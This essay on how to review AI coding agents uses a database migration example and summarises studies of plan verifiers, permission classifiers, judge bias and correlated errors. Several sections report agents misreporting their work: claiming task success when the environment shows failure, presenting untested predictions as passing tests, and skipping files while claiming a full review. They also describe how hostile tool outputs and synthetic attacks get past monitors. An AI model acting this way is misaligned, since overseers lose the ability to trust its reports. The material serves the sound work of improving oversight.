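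The checklist would catch the existing column, but it would catch the shared database only if somebody had recorded the need for consent as a precondition. It would accept `pytest tests/unit -q` because the command is valid, its folder exists and it will run. Rezaeian and colleagues warn that an executable sequence can still be wrong, unsafe or contrary to what the user wants. A plan reviewer also has to assess whether each check in the plan could reveal the problem it is meant to find.

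### What the verifier changed

Rezaeian and colleagues tested the arrangement on 200 tasks from BFCL v3, a test of multi-step tool calls, and 200 from ToolSandbox, whose tools change a simulated state. They also ran all 164 Airline and Retail tasks from τ³-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers. Some agents worked without a plan, some followed an unchecked plan, and some followed a plan that had gone through the verifier, with up to five candidate plans per task. Each cell below gives the share of runs in which every tool call was executable, then the share that completed the task.

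| Tasks and acting model | No plan | Unchecked plan | Checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, GPT-5.4 | 69% / 61% | 47% / 94% | 94% / 94% |
| ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 | 74% / 59% | 48% / 69% | 94% / 63% |
| BFCL, Llama-4 Maverick | 37% / 27% | 5% / 74% | 88% / 79% |
| Airline and Retail, GPT-5.4 | 95% / 43% | 93% / 51% | 93% / 46% |

On BFCL and ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4's share of fully executable runs was roughly twice as high with a checked plan as with an unchecked one. Part of that gap arose because following an unchecked plan led to more invalid calls than having no plan. Compared with no plan, a checked plan raised the share by 25 percentage points on BFCL and 20 on ToolSandbox.

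Checking plans changed task completion much less, because agents often recovered from invalid calls. In one example, a tool rejects an agent's attempt to delete a contact by phone number, so the agent looks up the contact's identifier and uses that instead. With Llama-4 Maverick on BFCL, 138 of the 148 successful runs with an unchecked plan had recovered from an invalid call. The verifier mainly helped agents avoid these extra steps. That matters when a failed call takes a lot of time or money, but a rejected call is usually less dangerous than a wrong one that the system accepts.

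Checking plans showed no clear benefit on the Airline and Retail tasks. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve there, since over 90% of its runs were already fully executable. Llama-4 Maverick had plenty of room, but 60% of its runs were fully executable with unchecked plans and 51% with checked ones. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a customer's replies and changes in state may make advance plans out of date, but they did not test this.

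A closer comparison used the same 164 tasks and started each condition from the same initial plan. Adding a GPT-5.4 verifier raised the share of fully executable runs by 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to +3.0) and used 40,700 more tokens and 177 more seconds per task. With the older GPT-4.1 as verifier, task completion fell by 8.5 points. These comparisons do not separate the value of checking from the effects of rewriting the plan and spending more computation.

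### Reviewers with different inputs

A second study found larger gains in task completion, but only with a capable verifier. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) placed a verifier between a planner and the model that carries out the plan. The verifier checked whether the plan was complete and executable and whether its steps depended on each other correctly. Models asked to find faults tend to report too many, so the researchers instructed the verifier to approve the plan unless it found a concrete defect. The planner could revise the plan up to twice.

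On MCP-Atlas, a test of open-ended tool use, plans by GLM-5.1 led to 69.9% accuracy without a verifier and 83.8% with GPT-5.4 as verifier. The best team without a verifier, which used GPT-5.4 as planner, reached 80.4%. Accuracy fell to 75.3% when GLM-5.1 checked GPT-5.4's plans and stayed at 80.4% when GPT-5.4 checked its own. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only when it could have planned better than the planner. The accuracy figures for teams without a verifier are uncertain by 2 to 3 points, so the 14-point gain for GLM-5.1's plans is more certain than the 3-point lead over the best team without a verifier.

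This verifier judged the plan before the executing model had called any tools, so it had no observations from the execution. Approving by default makes sense here because a missing fact should not count as a defect, but it also means a plan with an unknown `DATABASE_URL` would probably pass.

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, gave a judge even less information, only a household goal and a list of actions, with no images or simulator. The lists came from 100 recorded episodes of people controlling a simulated robot, so the errors were human ones. In a single pass, four models found between 68 and 80% of the faulty or missing actions, while a rule-based baseline found 22%. Between 85 and 100% of the models' flags were correct.

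Many of these faults were visible in the text, such as switching a microwave off before switching it on. But in one episode, where the goal was to set a dinner table, the action list showed a plate being picked up and placed on the table twice. The judge flagged the second pickup as a repetition, although it was of a different plate. The list gave each object's type without identifying the individual object, so moving one plate twice looked the same as laying two plates. The plans in Lu and colleagues' kitchen number every object, which would have distinguished the two plates. A declared command often includes this kind of detail when a description omits it.

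A third kind of reviewer had the actor's full history but still made little difference. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used planning puzzles in which a hidden formal model determines whether each action is possible. An impossible action ended the run. A critic, a separate call to the same model with no tools of its own, reviewed every action before it took effect.

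Across 160 runs on solvable tasks, impossible actions ended 66% of runs with the critic and 67% of runs without it. The critic's rejections also used up the agent's budget of calls, and 15.0% of runs with the critic ran out, compared with 0.6% without it. Runs with the critic used 1.8 times as many tokens. The critic did not improve the success rate of any of the four models.

The critic read a history with many commands and few observations. A successful action returned only an acknowledgement, and the agents asked for the current state before just 7% of their actions. The critic therefore had to reconstruct the state from the rules and earlier moves. A perfect reasoner could have done this, so the critic did not always lack evidence. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 in larger and smaller versions, are old and were not trained for long reasoning, and newer ones may do better.

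These studies used different models and tasks, so their results do not isolate the effect of the reviewers' inputs. Isolating that effect requires an experiment that changes the input while keeping the reviewer and the faults the same.

### Whether review separates sound from faulty proposals

In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested how many planned actions a reviewer should judge in one call. They took a correct plan in a simulated shop and made a faulty copy by replacing one action that changes the database. They used real order, item and customer identifiers and kept only errors that the system would accept. For example, one faulty copy exchanged an item for a variant the customer had not requested.

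The reviewer then judged the last one, two, three, five or eight actions, ending with the one that differed between the sound and faulty versions. It judged each version in a separate call. In the longer windows, the earlier actions were treated as not yet executed, so the reviewer did not see their observations. A reviewer that has to approve a whole plan in advance is in a similar position.

The table shows how often two of the six reviewers rejected the faulty and the sound versions.

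| Actions in one review | Llama 3.3 70B: faulty / sound | Claude Opus 4.8: faulty / sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% / 41.9% | 98.5% / 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% / 19.4% | 100% / 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% / 54.8% | 100% / 32.3% |
| 5 | 91.5% / 80.6% | 100% / 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% / 93.5% | 100% / 100% |

Recall rises with window length, so a developer who measured only recall would choose eight actions. At that length, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected everything. Han and colleagues therefore score each window by the paired difference. This peaked at one or two actions for all six reviewers, both in the shop and in AppWorld, a second environment in which agents operate several apps. Claude Opus 4.8 reached +95 percentage points with one action in the shop. Review before execution can therefore separate sound from faulty proposals very well, but most of these reviewers did little more than reject when windows were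 long.

Rejections rose even though the instructions marked unexecuted steps, stated that a missing observation was not evidence of an error, and required reviewers to name a specific fault.

To find the cause, Han and colleagues restored the missing observations from a run of the correct plan. In the shop, Llama 3.3 70B's rejection rate for sound eight-action windows fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, and the paired difference rose from +3.5 to +49 percentage points. With meaningless text in place of the observations, the rejection rate was 96.8%. Observations predicted by a model helped very little at that length. In AppWorld, restoring the observations removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections, so missing observations were a major cause but evidently not the only one.

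The figures for sound proposals in the shop come from only 31 cases, and the reviewers rejected sound model-written drafts less often than they rejected these reference plans. The errors were planted, one per window and always at the end. Reviewers did worse on errors earlier in the window, which makes long windows look even worse. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model caught all errors at the end of an eight-action window but only 24% of those in the fourth position.

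For the migration, these results favour reviewing `alembic upgrade head` just before it runs, then reviewing the test command once the migration's output is available. Reviewing the whole plan is still useful for questions that can be answered before any command runs, such as whether the chosen tests use the database. The reviewer should not have to predict how the tests will go before the migration has run.

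### Which context is worth its cost

Sending the reviewer every file and setting would be expensive and probably harmful, because extra context can distract it. The extra tokens in the Airline and Retail tasks produced no measurable improvement, and in Zhu and Pu's experiment, irrelevant log detail led several models to name a fault's origin without evidence.

But these results do not count against every addition. The 40,700 tokens covered up to five rounds of checking and rewriting plans, whereas a database address takes one line. In Han and colleagues' shop, real observations helped and padding did not, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length. They also found that reviewing more actions per call saved little. Going from two to eight saves Llama 3.3 70B about 246 tokens per action but loses 57 percentage points of paired difference.

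A developer can choose the context by asking, for each item, whether another plausible value would change the verdict. The items to include are then the address in `DATABASE_URL`, the folder in the pytest command, the list of columns, and the pending migration scripts, since one of them might delete a column. The developer can leave out progress messages from installing packages, and also the names of the 212 tests that passed if the reviewer knows which folders they came from.

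The test works only if the developer thinks of the value that would matter. Developers are less likely to miss it if they start from the command and ask which files and variables it will read and what it will change. For `alembic upgrade head`, those questions lead to the settings script, the database address, the version table and the pending scripts, even if nobody suspects that the database is shared.

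A reviewer should be able to say what information is missing. Han and colleagues also let reviewers defer a decision, and in 18 of the 19 deferrals on sound eight-action windows, the reviewer cited a missing observation. Deferring did not make the reviewers better at separating sound from faulty proposals, but it replaced an unexplained rejection with a request that somebody could meet. For the migration plan, a useful reply would mark the target as not verified and ask which database `DATABASE_URL` points to.

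## What to keep from the reviewer, and what independence means

Developers can also show a reviewer too much. Suppose the agent working on the customer table sends its reviewer the migration script, the test output, and a paragraph in which it says that the target is a test database and that the unit tests cover everything relevant. The paragraph is the agent's account of the evidence, not evidence like the script and the output, and if the agent is wrong about the database, a reviewer who reads it may make the same mistake. Developers withhold such material to keep the reviewer "independent", but people use that word for several different arrangements.

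### Four kinds of independence

A reviewer can have a separate role, in which its only job is to judge the work. It can have a separate context, a new conversation without the agent's account. It can be a different model from the agent. It can also gather its own evidence by inspecting the files or the database. Each of these is possible without the others, as four ways of checking the migration show.

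| Arrangement | What is independent | What it still shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A second call to the same model gets the whole conversation and is told only to judge | Role | Model, explanations, evidence |
| The same model starts a new conversation with the changed files and saved test output, and repairs whatever it dislikes | Context | Model, evidence, the job of finishing the work |
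| The user switches to another company's model mid-conversation and asks it to continue and check as it goes | Model | Explanations, evidence, the job of finishing the work |
| The agent lists the table's columns again before it reports | Evidence | Role, explanations, model |

Giving the review to a separate role removes the pressure to finish the task, but it doesn't protect the reviewer from a wrong diagnosis it reads in the agent's own words. A different model may not share the agent's blind spots, but the same incomplete test output will still mislead it.

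The UT Austin slides include a question for students about which of four set-ups gives the most independent challenge to a change made by Codex. The recommended answer is a new, read-only review by Claude, which receives only the change and the current code. One alternative gives Claude the full transcript and asks whether it agrees with the diagnosis. Claude is a different model from Codex, but here it starts from the conclusion it is supposed to test. Another lets the reviewer silently repair what it finds, so the repairs go unreviewed.

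### The agent's own account

*Self-Attribution Bias* measures how a model judges its own work in the conversation that produced it. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated code changes and other actions, which were presented either as material from the user in a new conversation or in the model's own earlier turn. In one experiment, the models rated fixes for real software problems, and each project's own tests determined which fixes worked.

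When a model rated fixes in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing fixes with an AUROC of 0.99 (the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a fix from its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply, mainly because it rated failing fixes too highly. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code was presented as its own.

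Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code usually changed its score by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias therefore seems to come from where the work appears in the conversation, and removing the author's name would not fix it. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. It nearly disappeared when another model's code was in the same place, so a developer who tests a self-check on stored examples from other models will overestimate how well the check works. The experiments used short tasks and models from 2024 and 2025, and the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

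Starting a new conversation with the same model is an easy way to avoid most of this bias. It is less certain that this also helps the model find more errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new session scored an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review there. Only the gap between the new session and the second review was statistically robust, and those two conditions also differed in the language of the review. The paper's first version claimed that a new session was clearly better than a single review in the original session, but Song withdrew that claim after failing to confirm that the records of one run were unedited model output. The records of the other runs are also unverified.

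The reviewer in the new session found 13% of the errors that concerned whether the work would function in its intended setting, and the original session found 18%. Song did not test this difference. Both rates are poor, but a reviewer that receives only the finished text has especially little evidence for finding this kind of error. Starting a new session removes the agent's explanations, and it also removes the observations unless somebody copies them across.

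It is better to separate the agent's assertions from the evidence needed to check them. For the migration, the harness would withhold the agent's statement that this is a test database and supply the value of `DATABASE_URL`. It would also replace the agent's assurance that the tests are adequate with the test command and its output. Completion claims are an exception, because a reviewer of finished work has to know what the agent claims in order to check it. The harness can present them as claims to be checked.

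The agent's reasons are sometimes useful, and the UT Austin procedure lets the reviewer see them only after it has reported its findings from the change and the acceptance criteria. The agent then answers every finding and may object if it can cite evidence. In the slides' example, the reviewer reports that no test covers two customers who share a user number, and the agent points to an existing test that fails on the old code. The reviewer checks that test in the next round. By then it has already reached its own findings, and the agent's reply gives it evidence it can check. If a serious disagreement remains after the last permitted round, a person decides.

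### What two deployed reviewers see

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Both mainly check whether an action is permitted and safe. Auto-review reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex can work freely. Auto mode reviews shell commands, web requests and other actions that fixed rules have not already allowed. The table draws on OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* and the original accounts by Trębacz and colleagues and by Anthropic.

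| | Auto-review, April 2026 | Auto mode, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | Yes | No |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Commands and other tool calls | Relevant ones, and the exact request | Yes |
| Tool outputs | Relevant ones | No |
| Looks up missing facts | Rarely, with read-only checks | No |
| Reviewing model | GPT-5.4 Thinking, low reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

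Each reviewer has a separate role and reads a shortened record, but its model comes from the same company as the agent's. Neither reviewer normally gathers its own evidence.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what the reviewing model, which it calls the classifier, can see. Those messages may contain persuasive excuses, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier, and Anthropic wants the classifier to judge what the agent did without reading its justification. It also removes tool outputs because hostile content in them can mislead the classifier. Anthropic argues that the classifier seldom needs these outputs, because an action the user never authorised remains unauthorised whatever prompted it.

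Anthropic compared this view with two others. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse on its test set of overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence over the classifier. But the comparison added messages and outputs together, so it is unclear which of them caused the decline. The other view contained only tool calls. With it, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested, because the view left out their requests. Anthropic published no figures for either alternative.

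Anthropic accepts a limitation in what it chose to show the classifier. If an agent issues a command to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or invented it. Auto-review could check this if the list were among the outputs it receives.

### Permission needs less evidence than correctness

Hiding tool results from the classifier does less harm than it first appears, because the classifier checks whether the user gave permission. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent searches the computing cluster, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier can block this without seeing the search results, since the user did not name that job and it may belong to somebody else. If the user had named the job, the classifier could approve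 the command without them too. Hiding the results can lead the classifier to block a deletion wrongly, for instance when the search finds only one job and it is the user's. The agent can then ask the user which job to cancel.

A reviewer checking correctness has no such fallback. When the agent reports that it has cancelled the job, the user's messages and the command show what the agent was supposed to do and what it tried to do. Only the cluster's response, or a later look at the cluster, shows whether the job stopped. In the migration example, the user's request to check that nothing breaks clearly permits `pytest tests -q`, but the reviewer needs the test results to tell whether anything broke.

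Permission can also depend on the environment, because a reviewer has to know what an action will do to judge whether the user agreed to it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which a user would expect to delete old build files and rebuild a program. `make clean` runs instructions from a file in the project. For the same request and command, those instructions delete only the build files in one project but delete the source code and its history in another.

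To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command calls a tool that destroys a protected file, and 102 safe versions with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The agent caused harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks under six existing safeguards, and in 7.8% under their own reviewer, which receives a report of what the command did in a disposable copy of the project. That reviewer blocked 1.0% of the safe versions. The six safeguards included auto mode, but with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier, so the result does not measure Anthropic's product. The tasks also hide the harm on purpose, which makes text-based reviewers look worse than they would on ordinary work.

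Anthropic has since restored some facts about the environment. According to its August 2026 account, the classifier is now told whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, and which files have unsaved changes before a command that could discard them. Anthropic's configuration guide describes how users can list the repositories, storage areas and web domains that their organisation trusts. Anthropic made these additions after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but new rules on handling data were introduced at the same time, so the added facts may not account for the whole drop.

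In this design, the harness itself collects a few chosen facts for the reviewer and leaves out the rest of the tool outputs. This keeps out the agent's explanations and lets in little hostile content, but the reviewer misses any fact that nobody chose to collect. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says the classifier may allow a risky action if it lacks context about the user's environment. One example of such context is that `DATABASE_URL` points to a shared database.

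### What the companies report

All the results in this table are the companies' own.

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: real requests to leave the sandbox | Not stated | 99.1% approved |
| OpenAI: synthetic overeager actions | Not stated | 90.3% denied |
| OpenAI: synthetic actions prompted by hostile content | Not stated | 99.3% denied |
| OpenAI: a hard monitoring test, scored by whole runs | Not stated | 96.1% had an action denied |
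| Anthropic: employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Anthropic: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% let through |
| Anthropic: synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% let through |

The 90.3% at OpenAI and the 17% miss rate at Anthropic don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI generated its overeager cases, while Anthropic collected its own from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it later. Real cases of this kind are scarce. Anthropic had 52, and its reviewer missed about nine, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 99.3% covers three categories of attack, and it falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering with data are included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses were not serious enough to deny.

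OpenAI also gives an example in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and the other 720 go to its reviewer, Auto-review, which denies seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stops to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Alone, it missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reasons at greater length about the actions the first one flags. Adding it cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, so more than half of the final misses were actions that the first stage had flagged and the second allowed.

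In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent moved to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. The user had asked for tidying, not for history to be overwritten. In other misses, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. It found apparent permission but did not check whether that permission covered everything the action would affect. Longer reasoning increased the misses, perhaps because it gave the classifier more opportunity to find a justification. Anthropic tried to correct the problem with better instructions, but every version did more harm than good.

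In these errors, the classifier had the user's words but inferred too much from them, which is a different problem from a missing database address. In the migration example, "add a region column" permits changing the customer table somewhere. It does not obviously permit changing a database that other teams use, and neither does an earlier approval of the same migration on a private copy.

Both companies no longer leave some of these decisions to the model's reading of the conversation. Anthropic now has a category of actions, including sending secrets to outside parties, that the classifier is designed never to approve, whatever the user has said. When a Codex user overrides a denial, OpenAI's software records the approval only for that exact action and for one retry. The reviewer sees the override but still applies its policy.

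### Compared with people

Anthropic's August 2026 study compared its classifier with the human approvers it replaces. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one of each tester's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

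The study is good evidence that people stop reading these requests. It is weaker evidence about a careful engineer working on their own system, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so they did little to test the classifier's known weakness in judging consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. By November 2026, auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

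### Choosing a different model

A developer who has separated the reviewer's role and context from the agent's may still use the same model for both. Many studies have found that models favour their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Hiding the models' names does little to help, since the bias was about 8% smaller when judges could see which model had written each answer.

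A strong model might prefer its own answers simply because they are better, so comparing judgments of the same answer matters. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier measurements for confusing self-preference bias with answer quality and uses reference judgments to separate them. The bias varies between models. On one set of difficult prompts, *UDA* (2025) found that some judges overrated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

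Choosing another company's model as the reviewer keeps a model from judging its own work, but a judge may also favour models that resemble it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine models marked the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Models received higher marks the more their mistakes resembled the judge's, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

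Even without favouritism, a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) points out. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two of the 71 models tested were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

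The judgments in these studies were of single answers, so the figures do not apply directly to agent transcripts, though the mechanism presumably does. For example, if the agent takes "the test suite" to mean `tests/unit`, a reviewer that interprets the phrase the same way will find nothing wrong with the command.

### Adding more reviewers

Several reviewers who agree seem more reliable than one, but their agreement means less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much less with a standard formula:

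n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The result, n_eff, is the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise estimate of the average error rate. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.206 when choosing the better of two answers. The formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges.

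The strongest models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right in 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. It would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another.

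Errors were much less correlated between frontier models and small open models, at only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made many more mistakes, and the mixed panel was right in 91.5% of the comparisons, slightly less often than the three frontier models from different companies.

Anthropic's study of human approvers shows a more extreme case of the same problem. Its counts imply a correlation of about 0.09 between the testers' misses and the classifier's, so the misses were close to independent. Yet the testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

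When models appear to make the same errors, some of that agreement may come from the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judging model. The possible causes it lists include shared training and literal reading, but also unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the human raters whose marks served as the answer key.

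Asking one model several times gives even less independence than asking several models. If a reviewer flags a view with probability *q*, a majority of three separate answers flags it with probability 3q² − 2q³. For *q* = 0.8 this is about 0.90, and for *q* = 0.2 it is about 0.10. Voting makes the reviewer more consistent, which raises its catch rate for faults it usually catches and lowers it for faults it usually misses.

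Mohammadi tested such a vote on the simulated support desk, using three randomly varied answers from the judge that saw every step. The vote missed 42 of the 50 replies containing an invented promise. In 32 of those 42 cases, none of the three answers flagged the run, and in the other 10 only one did. Flagging a run whenever any answer flagged it would have raised recall on these faults from 16% to 36%, with false alarms on 2% of clean runs, but Mohammadi chose that rule after seeing the votes. Across all the faults, voting took three times as long as a single judgment and brought no measurable gain. The test used only one small model and three votes, and a larger model's answers might vary more usefully. Before adding repeated judgments, a developer can check whether the reviewer misses different faults when it judges the same runs again.

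Even a panel of unrelated models usually receives the same view of the agent's work. If that view leaves out a command or an output, adding more votes can't make up for the omission.

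## How a review can pass work that nobody observed

A reviewer may not see a test result because somebody left it out or because nobody ran the tests. Suppose the migration agent reports that the column is in place and the test suite passes. The report reads the same in both cases, so the reviewer can approve it even though nobody saw the tests run.

### Four states behind one sentence

| What happened | In the migration example |
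|---|---|
| The check ran and passed | The agent ran `pytest tests -q` on the final code, and every test passed |
| The check ran and failed | Two integration tests failed, and the agent decided that they had nothing to do with its change |
| The check never ran | The agent planned the test run, turned to another problem and never issued the command |
| The check ran on something else | The agent ran only `tests/unit`, or ran every test but then edited the code again |

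If the tests passed, the user can accept the work. If they failed, the user should read the error messages. If they never ran, or ran only on an earlier version or a subset, somebody has to run all of them on the current version.

A check that ran on something other than the work under review is the hardest problem to notice, because the transcript still contains a real test command and its "212 passed" result. A reviewer that only confirms that tests ran will approve the work.

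### How "not run" becomes "passed"

Suppose the agent applies the migration without an error message, but the tests never run afterward. The agent's prompt still contains "212 passed" from before the change, and a new column rarely breaks anything, so the agent reasonably predicts that the tests would pass. But it writes in its final report that the test suite passes, and a reader can't tell that this was a prediction.

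The reviewer receives the user's request and the agent's report. The user asked for a column and for a check that nothing breaks. The report mentions both and is consistent, so the reviewer passes the work. The user may well treat this approval as a second observation of the tests, even though the reviewer saw only the agent's sentence about them.

Suppose 100 reports make the same claim, and 30 of them have no adequate test run behind them. If nothing in the reports shows which 30 these are, the reviewer approves both groups at the same rate, say 90%. It approves 63 of the 70 sound reports and 27 of the other 30. Of the 90 approved reports, 27 lack an adequate test run, which is still 30%, so the review has not reduced the share of such reports.

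A reviewer that also has the transcript could look for the test command and its output. It does not always do so.

### Judges and confident endings

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. Most of the runs came from τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers and a program compares the final state with the correct one. Eight models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I'm unable to". The agent claimed success in 616 failures (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs) and admitted failure or handed the case over in 753. The other 361 were ambiguous.

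The share ranged from 13% of GPT-5.2's failures to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. The share was nearly half in the airline and retail cases but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Advani treats the link to independent checking as a hypothesis to test, since telecoms produced only 15 false successes and may differ in other ways.

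Five judge models then read about 200 transcripts, roughly half of them false successes and half real ones, and assessed whether the agent had completed the task. The highest AUROC for any combination of judge and prompt was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it when Advani removed the agent's last message, and scored 0.58 with the message included. A checklist of things to verify did not improve the 0.58 score, and the full task specification raised it only to 0.63.

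Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. They were more likely to recognise a failure when the agent admitted it than when the agent claimed success. In a small follow-up test, GPT-4o rewrote admissions of failure as confident announcements, with the tool calls unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

Simple classifiers trained on the words in the transcripts did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tasks. When Advani used one to flag the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and classifiers trained on airline cases did much worse on retail cases and vice versa. Because they detect typical phrases and do not check the database, they are more useful for choosing which runs to inspect than for deciding whether a claim is true.

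These results probably understate how well a good reviewer would do in 2026. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and could answer only yes or no. The phrase search also does not identify which action a message refers to, so an agent that truthfully reports one cancelled order but forgets a second may count as a false success. The judges did no better when Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, but there they saw only the names of the operations the agent had called, and every run in the set had failed.

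### Reviewers that skip files

Telling the reviewer to inspect the work itself is a precaution that can fail. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) show how in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, where the agents' tasks were themselves reviews. The agents had to audit a billing service's security, review a company's infrastructure settings, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, or turn a software team's backlog into a plan. Each task involved between 100 and 519 files, and the prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review.

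Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked in their makers' own coding tools. Each task's files fit in all eight models' context windows, so these models did not skip files for lack of room.

To measure how much agents read, Smyth and colleagues found the lines that occur in only one file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of these lines appeared in the output of any tool call, including calls by helper agents. This standard is generous, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file still read less than half of the lines. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had disclosed the gap.

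The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each set of files. The last column below gives the share of these defects that the agents failed to report.

| What the agent did | Runs | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

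In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Of these runs, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that disclosed the gap missed the most defects, but their users at least knew the review was partial.

These rates do not carry over to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The study still shows that current models can skip files in a review they could have finished and report it as complete.

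A reviewer's approval is therefore a completion claim too, and it can reflect any of the same four states. "I checked the changed files and found no problems" might mean that the reviewer read all of them, read some of them, or read an earlier version. Adding a second reviewer to check the first would repeat the problem if the second also read only a report.

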